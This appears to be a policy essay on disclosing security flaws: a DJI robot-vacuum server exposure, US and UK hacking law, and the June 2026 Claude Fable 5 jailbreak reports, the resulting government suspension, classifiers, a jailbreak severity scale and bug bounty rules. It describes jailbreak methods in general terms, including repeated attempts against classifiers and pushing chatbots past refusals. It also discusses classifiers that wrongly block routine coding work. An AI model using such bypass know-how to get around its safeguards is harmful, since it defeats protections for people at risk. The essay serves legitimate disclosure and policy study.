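No company can patch an AI model's ability to help people analyse apps. Anthropic could train Claude to refuse to analyse other companies' apps, but this would also stop people from adapting devices they own. Manufacturers who have assumed that no customer would bother to look at their servers most need the warning. There are too many of them to warn one by one, and the warning gives attackers little they don't already know, so a newspaper article is a sensible way to deliver it.

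Azdoufal soon found problems at another Chinese manufacturer, Meari, whose technology is in baby monitors and cameras sold under hundreds of brand names. The French MP Philippe Latombe described the case, without naming Azdoufal, in a parliamentary question, *Faille de sécurité dans les babyphones vendus par de nombreuses marques* (2026). He wrote that more than a million devices were exposed and that the European and American servers had been open for 1,041 days.

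### What happened in February

Sean Hollister of The Verge, a technology news site, watched part of the DJI case as it happened, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reproduces his report. His report and the other accounts together give roughly this order of events.

- Late January: DJI discovered the flaw in an internal review and began to repair it, by its own account. Azdoufal doesn't believe this.

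- Before 10 February: Azdoufal emailed DJI and got no immediate reply. TBPN Digest reports that the company's bug bounty site was entirely in Chinese. He was also posting about his discoveries on X as he made them. After he tagged DJI, the company replied there by private message and told him it had fixed the problem. He contacted The Verge, and Hollister told DJI about the flaw as well.

- 8 February: DJI released a patch, which didn't reach all of its servers.

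- 10 February: At 12:28 p.m. New York time, DJI told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, Azdoufal showed Hollister thousands of vacuums still reporting to his laptop. DJI had by then blocked access to other people's cameras and microphones, but not to their floor plans. It finished a second patch that day.

- 11 February: Azdoufal's program could no longer reach any vacuum, including his own.

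- 14 February: The Verge published its report.

- Late February: DJI fixed a separate flaw that let Azdoufal watch his own vacuum's video without entering its security PIN.

The date of his first email isn't clear, so it is hard to test DJI's claim that it found the flaw first. TBPN Digest also reports that the last gaps were closed after the demonstration aired. Hollister's account is more reliable on this because he wrote it that week and recorded what he saw each day.

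The Verge therefore published after DJI had fixed the main flaw but before it had fixed the others. Hollister described the PIN flaw, which was still open. He mentioned a worse one but wouldn't describe it until DJI had had more time. It was still unpatched on 17 February, according to DroneXL's *DJI ROMO security breach* (2026). In the interview that TBPN Digest summarised on 26 February, Azdoufal confirmed that one of the undisclosed flaws gave indirect access to other people's video. That was a small mistake. He gave no method, but he told anyone who wanted to spy on Romo owners that there was still a flaw to look for.

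DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI paid Azdoufal. The company confirmed paying an unnamed researcher $30,000 for a single discovery, and Azdoufal showed The Verge the email. At the time, DJI was promising to finish a broader upgrade of its systems within a month.

### Going to a reporter

The best reason for involving The Verge is that DJI was wrong when it told both Azdoufal and Hollister that it had fixed the problem. A finder working alone could only have contradicted the company, whereas Hollister could watch the vacuums appear on a map and ask DJI to explain them. DJI later admitted that its first patch had missed some servers. It might have noticed this without help, but until it did, strangers could have watched people in their homes.

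Hollister also did some of the triage. He suspected at first Claude had made up the robots, so he asked a colleague who was reviewing a Romo for its serial number. Azdoufal needed only that number to see that the machine was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home. This was the sort of known-answer test that Brooks never ran, and the owner had agreed to it.

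There are good arguments on the other side. Azdoufal posted his discovery on X before DJI finished the repair, so publicity had already created some risk before any reporter was involved. He gave DJI very little time, and his demonstration let a journalist see data from thousands of people who hadn't agreed to it. A news story can also become part of a dispute unrelated to the flaw. In December 2025, the US government put DJI on a list of companies it considers a security risk, and DroneXL expected the company's opponents in Congress to use the footage.

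Azdoufal told Hollister that he hadn't followed the usual rules and that doing so would probably have left the flaw open for much longer. He may be right, but CERT/CC could have contacted DJI privately for him, as it did with OpenAI for David Kuszmar. That would probably have been slower than going through a reporter with a deadline, and each extra day would have left thousands of cameras exposed.

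Calling The Verge was reasonable and probably shortened the exposure. Posting live on X was a poor choice because it told everyone at once, so nobody could withhold anything. DroneXL concludes that Azdoufal handled the matter "exactly right" and praises him for going to the company and waiting, but that is too generous, since he was livetweeting. It would have been better to email DJI, wait a few days, and then approach one reporter who agreed in advance to withhold anything unpatched.

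The same approach is riskier for the potter. Hollister could confirm the vacuum flaw without hurting anybody, and once DJI repaired its servers, the story couldn't help a burglar. A reporter can't confirm a weapon recipe without showing it to an expert, and the recipe remains dangerous after the developer fixes the chatbot. The potter could still tell a reporter that a company has ignored her, without handing over the transcript.

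### The US law on accidental access

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access computers without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. DJI's servers had accepted Azdoufal's own login, so the question in a case like his is whether he exceeded the access it gave him. He stressed to Hollister that he hadn't cracked or bypassed anything, but that helps him less than he may think.

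The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, which dates from May 2022, tells federal prosecutors when to bring charges. To charge someone with exceeding authorised access, they need to show all of the following:

- Code or configuration divides the computer into areas, such as user accounts. A line in a contract isn't enough.
- The person may use some areas and has no permission to enter others under any circumstances.
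- The person entered a forbidden area.
- The person knew the facts that made this unauthorised.
- A prosecution would serve the department's goals, which include protecting privacy.

The fourth condition protects someone who has just made an accidental discovery. When Azdoufal asked for one battery level and received thousands, he had no reason to expect the rest. But once he understood that the readings came from other people's homes, every further request was deliberate.

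He would have had an argument under the first condition, because the faulty server didn't separate one customer's machines from another's. A prosecutor could answer that the app tied each vacuum to its owner and put a PIN on the camera. Under the policy, a barrier can count even if it failed to keep anyone out. The department's examples of chargeable cases include a person who is allowed to use only their own account on a web service but opens somebody else's.

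Under the next protection, prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the person did, and meant to do, good-faith security research. The department defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make such products or their users safer. The word "solely" fits an accidental finder badly, since Azdoufal was not looking for a flaw when he began with a game controller. His best argument would be that he lacked knowledge at first and was doing research later. The two protections together might cover the whole episode, but only if he could show that his purpose changed when he realised what he had found.

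There is no report of anyone charging him. If a prosecutor had, the DOJ policy would have offered little protection, because a defendant can't enforce it in court. The policy also doesn't affect civil lawsuits, as Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research* points out, so a company can still sue.

Companies do threaten people who report security flaws. In 2017 Kevin Finisterre discovered that DJI had publicly exposed the keys to customer data, including photos of passports. DJI offered him $30,000 and then threatened him with the same Act, according to Techdirt's *Drone-Maker DJI Offers Bug Bounty Program, Then Threatens Bug-Finder With The CFAA* (2017). He turned down the money, which came with a confidentiality agreement that his lawyers distrusted, and published his findings. Azdoufal knows Finisterre, so he had some idea of what he was risking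 with DJI in 2026. He says a different company, Meari, threatened him by telling him that it knew where he lived and that he had committed a crime, according to PetaPixel's *Anyone Could Have Been Watching Your Kids on Certain Baby Monitors* (2026). Meari later paid him €24,000.

### Britain's missing defence

Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person also commits the basic offence only if they know at the time that the access is unauthorised. If Azdoufal had been in Britain, he would not have committed it with his first battery reading, but he could have been liable for any access after that. The Act has no defence for good-faith research.

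The protection that exists instead is informal. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform limited protections* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer said not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. The American policy offers roughly the same assurance, but with a written definition. The officer's answer is some comfort to a researcher whose company works with the police, but little to a vacuum owner the police don't know.

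The government promised in the May 2026 King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, to change the Act through a National Security Bill, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*. The stated aim was to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals", as quoted in DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026). Experts fear that the planned defence will cover only a very small share of researchers, according to The Mainstream's *UK cybercrime law reform proposals face criticism from security experts*. If it covers only professionals, it will not help people who discover something by accident.

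### Probing an AI model

Unlike Azdoufal, someone who tests a chatbot through her own account isn't entering anyone else's. She may be breaking the developer's terms of service, but under the 2022 policy, prosecutors won't bring a case under the Act merely because someone broke the terms of a service that is open to the public. The policy gives no protection under other laws, such as those on weapons.

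The developer can still close her account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. A hobbyist is more likely to be banned than prosecuted, and she may also lose the conversation she wanted to report.

Copyright law adds another uncertainty. The United States prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. Security researchers already have one. In October 2024 the Librarian followed the advice of the Register of Copyrights and refused a similar exemption for research on generative AI. The Register reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, through measures such as account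 bans, rather than from the law against bypassing locks.

The refusal left researchers unsure whether some ways of getting past a model's safeguards might break copyright law, though it didn't make testing a chatbot illegal. The Register had a point, since an exemption wouldn't have restored anyone's account. Still, a favourable decision in 2024 might have had influence well beyond copyright, because the Justice Department had taken its definition of good-faith research from the Register's 2021 advice on exemptions.

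### HackerOne's safe harbour

Private companies have tried to fill the gap. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard promise for AI testing. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), these companies also make limited exceptions to their terms of service and support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work.

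It is hard to say who has adopted the promise. SiliconANGLE named no adopters at the launch, and HackerOne doesn't appear to publish a list. HackerOne's customers can choose to adopt it, so a finder has to check the individual company's policy. Some firms have their own versions. IBM (2025), for example, uses nearly the same definition of good faith as the Justice Department but adds that the research must avoid harming IBM.

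Someone who never signed up to anything can benefit from the promise only if the company has adopted it. She may then benefit even if she had never heard of it, provided that she acted in good faith and the company's wording doesn't limit it to registered researchers. The promise covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If Anthropic had adopted it, Azdoufal could have relied on it for testing Claude but not for anything he did on DJI's servers.

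HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* guidance tells researchers to ask before doing anything borderline. Someone who finds something by accident can't ask beforehand, but she can ask before she looks again.

### Noticing, confirming and exploring

The legal and ethical risks both rise with each further look, so it helps to decide in advance where to stop.

| Stage | Azdoufal's case | A chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
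| Noticing: seeing something she didn't ask for | Battery readings from thousands of vacuums | A weapon recipe appears in an innocent conversation |
| Confirming: the smallest test that could show a mistake, with the consent of anyone affected | Testing a friend's vacuum and the reviewer's | Asking the developer to check its record of the chat |
| Exploring: looking for more data, more victims or other ways in | Cataloguing 6,700 devices | Asking for missing steps or trying the request on other models |

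Discovering by accident that you can access other people's devices is rarely a crime, and confirming it is usually defensible. A test with one consenting friend is enough to confirm it. Azdoufal says he tested the live camera and remote control with a friend, and there is no evidence that he watched strangers.

He did go on to explore, and during the nine-minute demonstration his laptop collected more than 100,000 messages, including details such as which rooms people's vacuums were cleaning. He also showed Hollister that he could reach a server DJI used before releasing its products. The scan made the story more vivid, but it wasn't needed to prove the flaw. The reviewer's vacuum alone disproved DJI's claim that it had resolved the issue, and DJI already knew how many vacuums it had sold.

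Repeating a test to confirm a finding is harder to justify with a chatbot than with a robot vacuum, because the harmful answer is itself dangerous and each repetition may produce a more effective one.

Anyone who wants to go beyond confirming what she found should get the company's written permission first. She should also keep a short record of what she did and when, without copying strangers' data into it, because she may later need evidence of her intentions. If the company sends a clear written order to stay out, she should stop testing at once. Under the 2022 policy, prosecutors treat her as unauthorised once she has received and understood the order. She can still report what she has already seen.

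## Two reports about Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Sammy Azdoufal posted about DJI's vacuums while the company was still repairing its servers, and DJI eventually paid him. Four months later, two reports about Anthropic's new AI model, Claude Fable 5, led to different results. A pseudonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had bypassed the model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed this and kept the model running. Researchers at Amazon wrote a paper about another bypass. The paper reached the US government, and by the end of that week nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5.

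Both bypasses relied on the way a user worded requests, and neither involved breaking into Anthropic's systems.

Anthropic had warned repeatedly that its Mythos models were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 was meant to solve this problem. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5 for defensive security work.

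### From launch to return

Anthropic's statements and the press reports give this order of events. Times are for Washington.

- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5. Pliny soon posted that he had "liberated" it, with screenshots and what he presented as the model's internal instructions, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

- By 11 June: Amazon's researchers found their bypass while stress-testing the model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

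- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. This account comes from Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, who spoke to people familiar with Amazon.

- 12 June, 1 p.m.: The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told reporters for Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

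- 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic received an export control order barring every foreign national from both models, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own staff. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script querying Fable 5 about once a minute, and it lost access at 9:59 p.m.

- 14 June: Senior technical staff from Anthropic arrived in Washington for talks. By 16 June the talks had ended without a deal.

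- 26 June: The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

- 30 June: The government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Which report prompted the order

Amazon's paper prompted the order. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* referred only to a report that the company believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, states that the order came after the government learned of the Amazon researchers' report. The press accounts, which draw on sources on both sides, agree, and none says that Pliny's post contributed to the decision.

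The two reports were easy to confuse. Schneier (2026) wrote in a short blog post, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days", and a reader's comment underneath credited Pliny.

Amazon's paper was one of several causes. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan both cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency export controls before the launch. Officials already had reasons to distrust Anthropic when Jassy warned them. The company had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, and officials suspected one of them of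 having ties to China. It had also fought the Pentagon earlier in the year over military use of its models.

### Three readings of the same paper

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, quotes the government's description of the finding as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner". Officials believed that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with their thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and had dismissed the problem as isolated. The source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. Amazon's warning was especially credible because Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a scandal.

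Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same weaknesses. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests. It also objected to the process because the letter didn't explain the danger in any detail.

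The two sides also disagree about that Friday morning. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Herrera and Nolan's source at the company said the ultimatum came with no earlier sign that the government saw Fable 5 as a security threat.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the paper at Anthropic's request. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used software with known weaknesses and new code with weaknesses they had planted. The model then found faults, repaired them and tested the repairs, as defenders do every day. She concludes that this was not a bypass, and that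 Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

Moussouris's opinion deserves a good deal of weight, though Anthropic chose her, and she seems to have been the only outside expert who had read the paper. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to a passage Willison quoted. Dozens of her colleagues signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop, they argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting weaknesses but "not uniquely good". The letter is weaker evidence about the paper, which Moussouris acknowledged her colleagues hadn't read.

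Anthropic and the government were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared the answers in the paper with answers from other models. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a threat because none surpassed Mythos's level, so the government was worried about the underlying model. The fact that weaker models can find easy faults doesn't rule out that the same wording could have gotten something worse out of Fable 5. Anthropic says the bypass reached only routine tasks, which its safeguards block as a precaution.

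On the published evidence, the order was disproportionate. The government could have asked its own technical staff to repeat Amazon's test on Fable 5 and on rival models, which would have taken days at most. Officials had to decide quickly because several companies were warning them and banks were potentially at risk, but 90 minutes left no time to check whether the warning was right. The suspension also took the model away from people who were using it to repair software.

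Anthropic's own publicity had made its case harder to make. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the company spent months stressing how dangerous these models were, then had to argue that models already on sale could do much the same.

### The new classifier

Anthropic brought Fable 5 back partly by training a new classifier with the government's help. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block anything that looks dangerous. Because they make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets past a classifier may therefore only get an answer to one of these probably harmless requests, and Anthropic says this is what happened in Amazon's case.

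The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's paper more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic. The figure covers that one technique, so it doesn't mean that 99% of all jailbreaks fail. Even a 1% failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99^100

or about 63%. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. It also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks, so somebody who tries 100 times is easier to catch.

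The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic admits the new classifier stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and that users had complained about refusals even before the change. Anthropic didn't give a figure for the extra refusals. If users made a million harmless coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly stopped an extra 0.5% of them, 5,000 more requests would fail each day, while very few attackers might be trying the technique.

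The benefit is also doubtful. Anthropic passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and tells the user. But in Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same weaknesses, so the block would do little to hinder an attacker who wanted only those. The new classifier may have done more to end the dispute than to stop attacks. In another essay, published by Luta Security in July, Moussouris argues that models that limit themselves are more dangerous than models with no guardrails. That goes too far as a general rule, since it would also apply to a model that refused to write ransomware, but she is right that defenders are hurt most when a filter blocks routine repairs.

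### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores.

- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
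- Breadth: how many kinds of attack does it help with?
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill with AI does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could an attacker get hold of the technique?

The total gives one of five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples for the top and bottom levels. The descriptions of the three middle levels in this table are illustrations, not Anthropic's definitions.

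| Level | Name | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or Informational | The model explains a database attack that common tutorials already teach |
| CJS-1 | Low | A skilled user gets slight help with one narrow task |
| CJS-2 | Medium | The help is real, but it covers few tasks or an expert must sort good answers from bad |
| CJS-3 | High | The help speeds up experts on several kinds of attack and is fairly easy to get |
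| CJS-4 | Critical | A publicly shared prompt turns off the safeguards for many kinds of attack |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. The reviewer can raise the final level, for example if nobody can fix the problem soon, but can't lower it. The rating also depends on the date. Log4Shell was a severe weakness in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before then would have rated highly, but one that lets a model find it today gives an attacker nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

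Suppose a man who looks after his choir's website asks a chatbot to tidy up some code. The chatbot points out a serious hidden weakness in the software the site runs on, and he finds that the same wording works on other programs. He reports it privately to the developer, whose reviewer might score it like this:

- Capability gain is 2 out of 4. Other public models miss these weaknesses, but half of the chatbot's findings are false alarms, so an attacker would still need expertise.
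- Breadth is low, because the wording reveals only one type of weakness.
- Ease of weaponisation is high, because the wording works the first time for someone with no special skill.
- Discoverability is zero if the developer trusts him to keep the technique confidential.

That would probably make it CJS-2. If he posted the wording online, discoverability would rise to the maximum, which might raise the report to CJS-3 even though the model hadn't changed. Keeping quiet therefore lowers the score, but only for a "trusted" finder, and a developer may not know whether to trust a stranger from a choir. The finder also can't work out the first score without deliberately asking other chatbots to look for weaknesses.

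A more serious fault is that the scale measures capability gain against whatever is already available. If five companies release models with the same dangerous ability and weak safeguards, each can point to the other four and rate a jailbreak of its own model at zero. This makes sense for a single jailbreak, because blocking one model achieves little when users can get the same help from the other four. But if every company rates jailbreaks this way, a growing danger across the industry could look like a series of harmless incidents.

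The scale might not have settled the June dispute either. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score zero for capability gain and count as CJS-0. The government would presumably have contested that score. With an agreed scale, both sides would at least have known which test to run first.

CNAS proposes that officials rate jailbreaks on a different scale. The criteria are how many subjects a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long conversations and independent work by the model, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could reproduce it. This scale would cover the potter's weapon recipe, which lies outside Anthropic's cyber scale. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system, modelled on the CVSS scale for software flaws. It grades capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI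 jailbreaks*).

### Posting for an audience

Pliny did not need a severity scale, because he took his finding straight to the public. According to Latent Space's podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*, he is well known for jailbreaking new models and leads a group of 28 hackers who favour "radical transparency". He had earlier turned down a jailbreaking challenge from Anthropic.

Posting in public gives a pseudonymous hacker like Pliny credit that a private report can't. He can't point to a degree or an employer, so his record of public jailbreaks is his main qualification. The argument over Connor Leahy's motives in 2019 was also partly about status, but Leahy was deciding whether to release one model, while Pliny's reputation depends on jailbreaking each new model that companies launch, preferably before anyone else does.

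Publicity also pressures the developer. Within days of the post, Anthropic had examined Pliny's examples, searched recent usage for signs of successful attacks and answered a reporter's questions. David Kuszmar, by contrast, spent weeks trying privately to get OpenAI to look at a working jailbreak. Anyone comparing the two cases might reasonably conclude that posting gets faster results, although Anthropic was probably watching closely that week anyway.

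The third attraction is proof, since other people can look at the screenshots and try the method. But the proof was weak here. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. One possible explanation is that Fable 5 passes sensitive requests to the older Opus 4.8, so a user may think he has beaten Fable 5 when the answer came from Opus 4.8. Anthropic added that users can get nearly all chatbots to continue after a refusal, a well-known weakness, and that doing so doesn't switch off the separate classifiers.

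Anthropic had an obvious interest in rejecting the claim, but it also had records that could show which model had answered, so its explanation is more convincing than the screenshots. The supposed internal instructions are also weak evidence, because Anthropic publishes such instructions itself and doesn't treat their exposure as a security risk.

If Pliny had been right, posting would have been much more dangerous, because it would have given everyone a method for getting help with explosives or cyberattacks before Anthropic could respond. He couldn't have been sure the material was harmless, since he was claiming the opposite.

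An audience makes this problem worse because it rewards the strongest version of a claim. "I have liberated Fable 5" is exciting. Few people would share "Fable 5 gave me some general chemistry after several refusals, and part of it may have come from an older model," though that is probably closer to the truth. Most readers can't check either version, and by the time the company replies, the finder has already had the attention. The reader who commented on Schneier's post compared Pliny to the philosopher Diogenes, even though the screenshots were disputed.

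Companies respond to the same incentive. 0din, a business that collects jailbreaks and sells AI security services, advertised that 11 techniques in its catalogue had worked on Fable 5 within hours of the launch. It called this number a minimum and expected it to rise when access returned. Customers can't tell from the count alone how serious the bypasses are, and 11 minor ones may matter less than one serious one.

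A finder whose private report goes unanswered can still get credit and pressure the developer without publishing the method, and loses only the public proof.

### Telling the government

Amazon rightly told Anthropic first, but it went to the government no more than two days after the launch, which left Anthropic very little time to respond. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days. A much shorter period would make sense for a flaw that let criminals attack banks, but the sample in Amazon's paper didn't show that kind of danger.

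There are good reasons to involve officials early. A developer loses money by withdrawing a product, so it may play down a report, as critics in the administration believed Anthropic had. Officials can also warn the people at risk and compare reports about several companies. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, a concern no single developer could have acted on.

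The main drawback is that officials can't adjust a classifier. They can ask, threaten or ban, and a senior politician who hears an alarming summary may choose a ban. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, President Trump approved the decision. It isn't clear whether Jassy expected this. Once he had passed the finding on, he had little control over how people used it, and it became part of disputes over Chinese access and the Pentagon that were unrelated to the bypass.

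A technical office such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, would have been a better first contact in government. CAISI belongs to the same department that issued the order. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If they had seen the paper before the Treasury Secretary did, they could have told him how its findings compared with what other models could do. They might still have recommended a pause, but they would have had evidence for it.

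Another finding supports this. Anthropic had invited Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5 before the launch. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that the institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days. That seems at least as serious as Amazon's result, but the institute reported its finding to people who expected it and knew how to interpret it, and Anthropic published an account of it with the model.

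Pliny looks for jailbreaks constantly and leads a group that does the same, and Amazon's researchers were testing the model as part of their work for one of the world's largest companies, so neither were accidental amateurs. An amateur's report is very unlikely to shut down a product within two days. Kuszmar found no interest when he wrote to government agencies about Time Bandit, whereas Jassy reached a cabinet member the same day.

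But the lesson about recipients applies to an amateur too, because who receives a finding can matter more than the finding itself. If the potter sends her account to the developer's safety staff, they can look up the conversation and test the model. A politician campaigning against the company might read her email aloud at a hearing, and her followers on X might try to get the recipe themselves. Before she writes to anyone, she should ask whether they can check the claim, what they can do about it and whether they are already in a dispute with the developer.

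## Bug bounties, report forms and proposals for a central office

The safety staff of the company that made the potter's chatbot could check her report fastest. In August 2026, no big American developer had an open route for reporting a weapons jailbreak to its safety staff. Researchers have proposed better routes, including a single office for the whole industry, and a demonstration of a shared report form already exists.

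### What each developer accepts

Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared five developers' rules that August. Companies often change such rules, so a finder should read the current version before sending anything.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak | Who can use it | Confidentiality | Paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (weapons) | Bug bounty | Researchers it accepts | Covers every prompt, answer, finding and message | Yes |
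| Anthropic (weapons) | Bug bounty | Researchers it accepts | No disclosure without consent, even after a fix | Yes |
| Anthropic (cyberattacks, Fable 5) | Open programme | Anyone | Finder may publish once the timing is agreed, and may tell other developers | No |
| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | Any user | Nothing to sign | No |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | Safety email address | Anyone | Nothing to sign | No |
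| Meta | None; its security programme excludes jailbreaks | – | – | – |

The potter would probably not be admitted to either weapons bounty, because she has no record as a tester and made her discovery before she applied. OpenAI's public bounty for safety problems doesn't seem to solve this, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no safe way for someone outside the weapons programmes to report a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer.

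Anthropic's cyber programme is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this to outside pressure, because Anthropic set the programme up after the government's action against Fable 5. That is plausible, but there may be another reason. Publishing the details of a cyber jailbreak does limited harm once the developer has blocked it and software owners have patched the weaknesses it revealed, whereas a weapon recipe stays dangerous. That difference would justify stricter rules about publishing a weapons jailbreak, but not about who may report one.

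Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting routes. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement. The legal form carries a warning that filling it in doesn't guarantee any action. Neither form has a place to explain a jailbreak method, which is a serious fault for a professional but matters less to the potter, who has no method to explain. The thumbs-down button marks the exact answer, so she wouldn't have to copy the recipe anywhere, but she would never know whether anybody had looked at her report.

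### What a bounty costs the finder

A finder who joins one of the weapons bounties may have to keep quiet indefinitely, and the agreements leave it unclear whether she can warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Suppose a chemist finds a prompt that works on four companies' chatbots and signs OpenAI's agreement so that she can report it there. She may then need OpenAI's consent to tell the other three companies or a government office. If she goes to CERT/CC before signing anything, it can contact all four.

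Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some capable people may agree. When OpenAI announced a biological weapons bounty for its GPT-5.5 model, most commenters on the forum Hacker News were critical, and one who was interested in the subject called the agreement "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of what skilled testers do, but a bounty that deters some of them will miss some jailbreaks.

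The companies also grade the reports themselves, usually against criteria they don't publish. A developer that rates a jailbreak as severe has to admit that its safeguards failed, so it has a reason to give a lower rating.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a risk could help someone prove negligence. That fear might explain why xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's evidence about a chemical weapon, but so might having too few staff to read reports, and nobody outside the company knows the reason.

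The developers have some good reasons for their rules. Confidentiality stops a finder from publishing a working jailbreak before the company can block it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that this danger is real. Choosing the testers also limits the number of reports. Curl's small team struggled with worthless reports about one program, and a paid, open bounty for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would attract far more.

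Google's argument that jailbreaks need long-term work is stronger than its critics allow. One of the pair found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining techniques that were already public. A company that fixed those one report at a time might never finish. But this is a poor reason to turn reports away, since developers need new examples to build and test a broader defence.

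Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements that keep the prompts and harmful answers secret but let the finder describe the work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Finders could also report the problem to governments and other affected developers. Under the proposal, companies would publish their grading criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert and keep their programmes open all year instead of for a month or two. These changes are sensible, and developers could make most of them quickly, but they would help professionals more than amateurs. The potter doesn't want to give a conference talk about her discovery, and mainly needs an address where someone will read her email.

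### Twelve forms compared

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems to developers, security organisations and public databases. Three allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's security form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, which collects cases of harm. Nine offer a way to make the problem public, and eight coordinate with other organisations.

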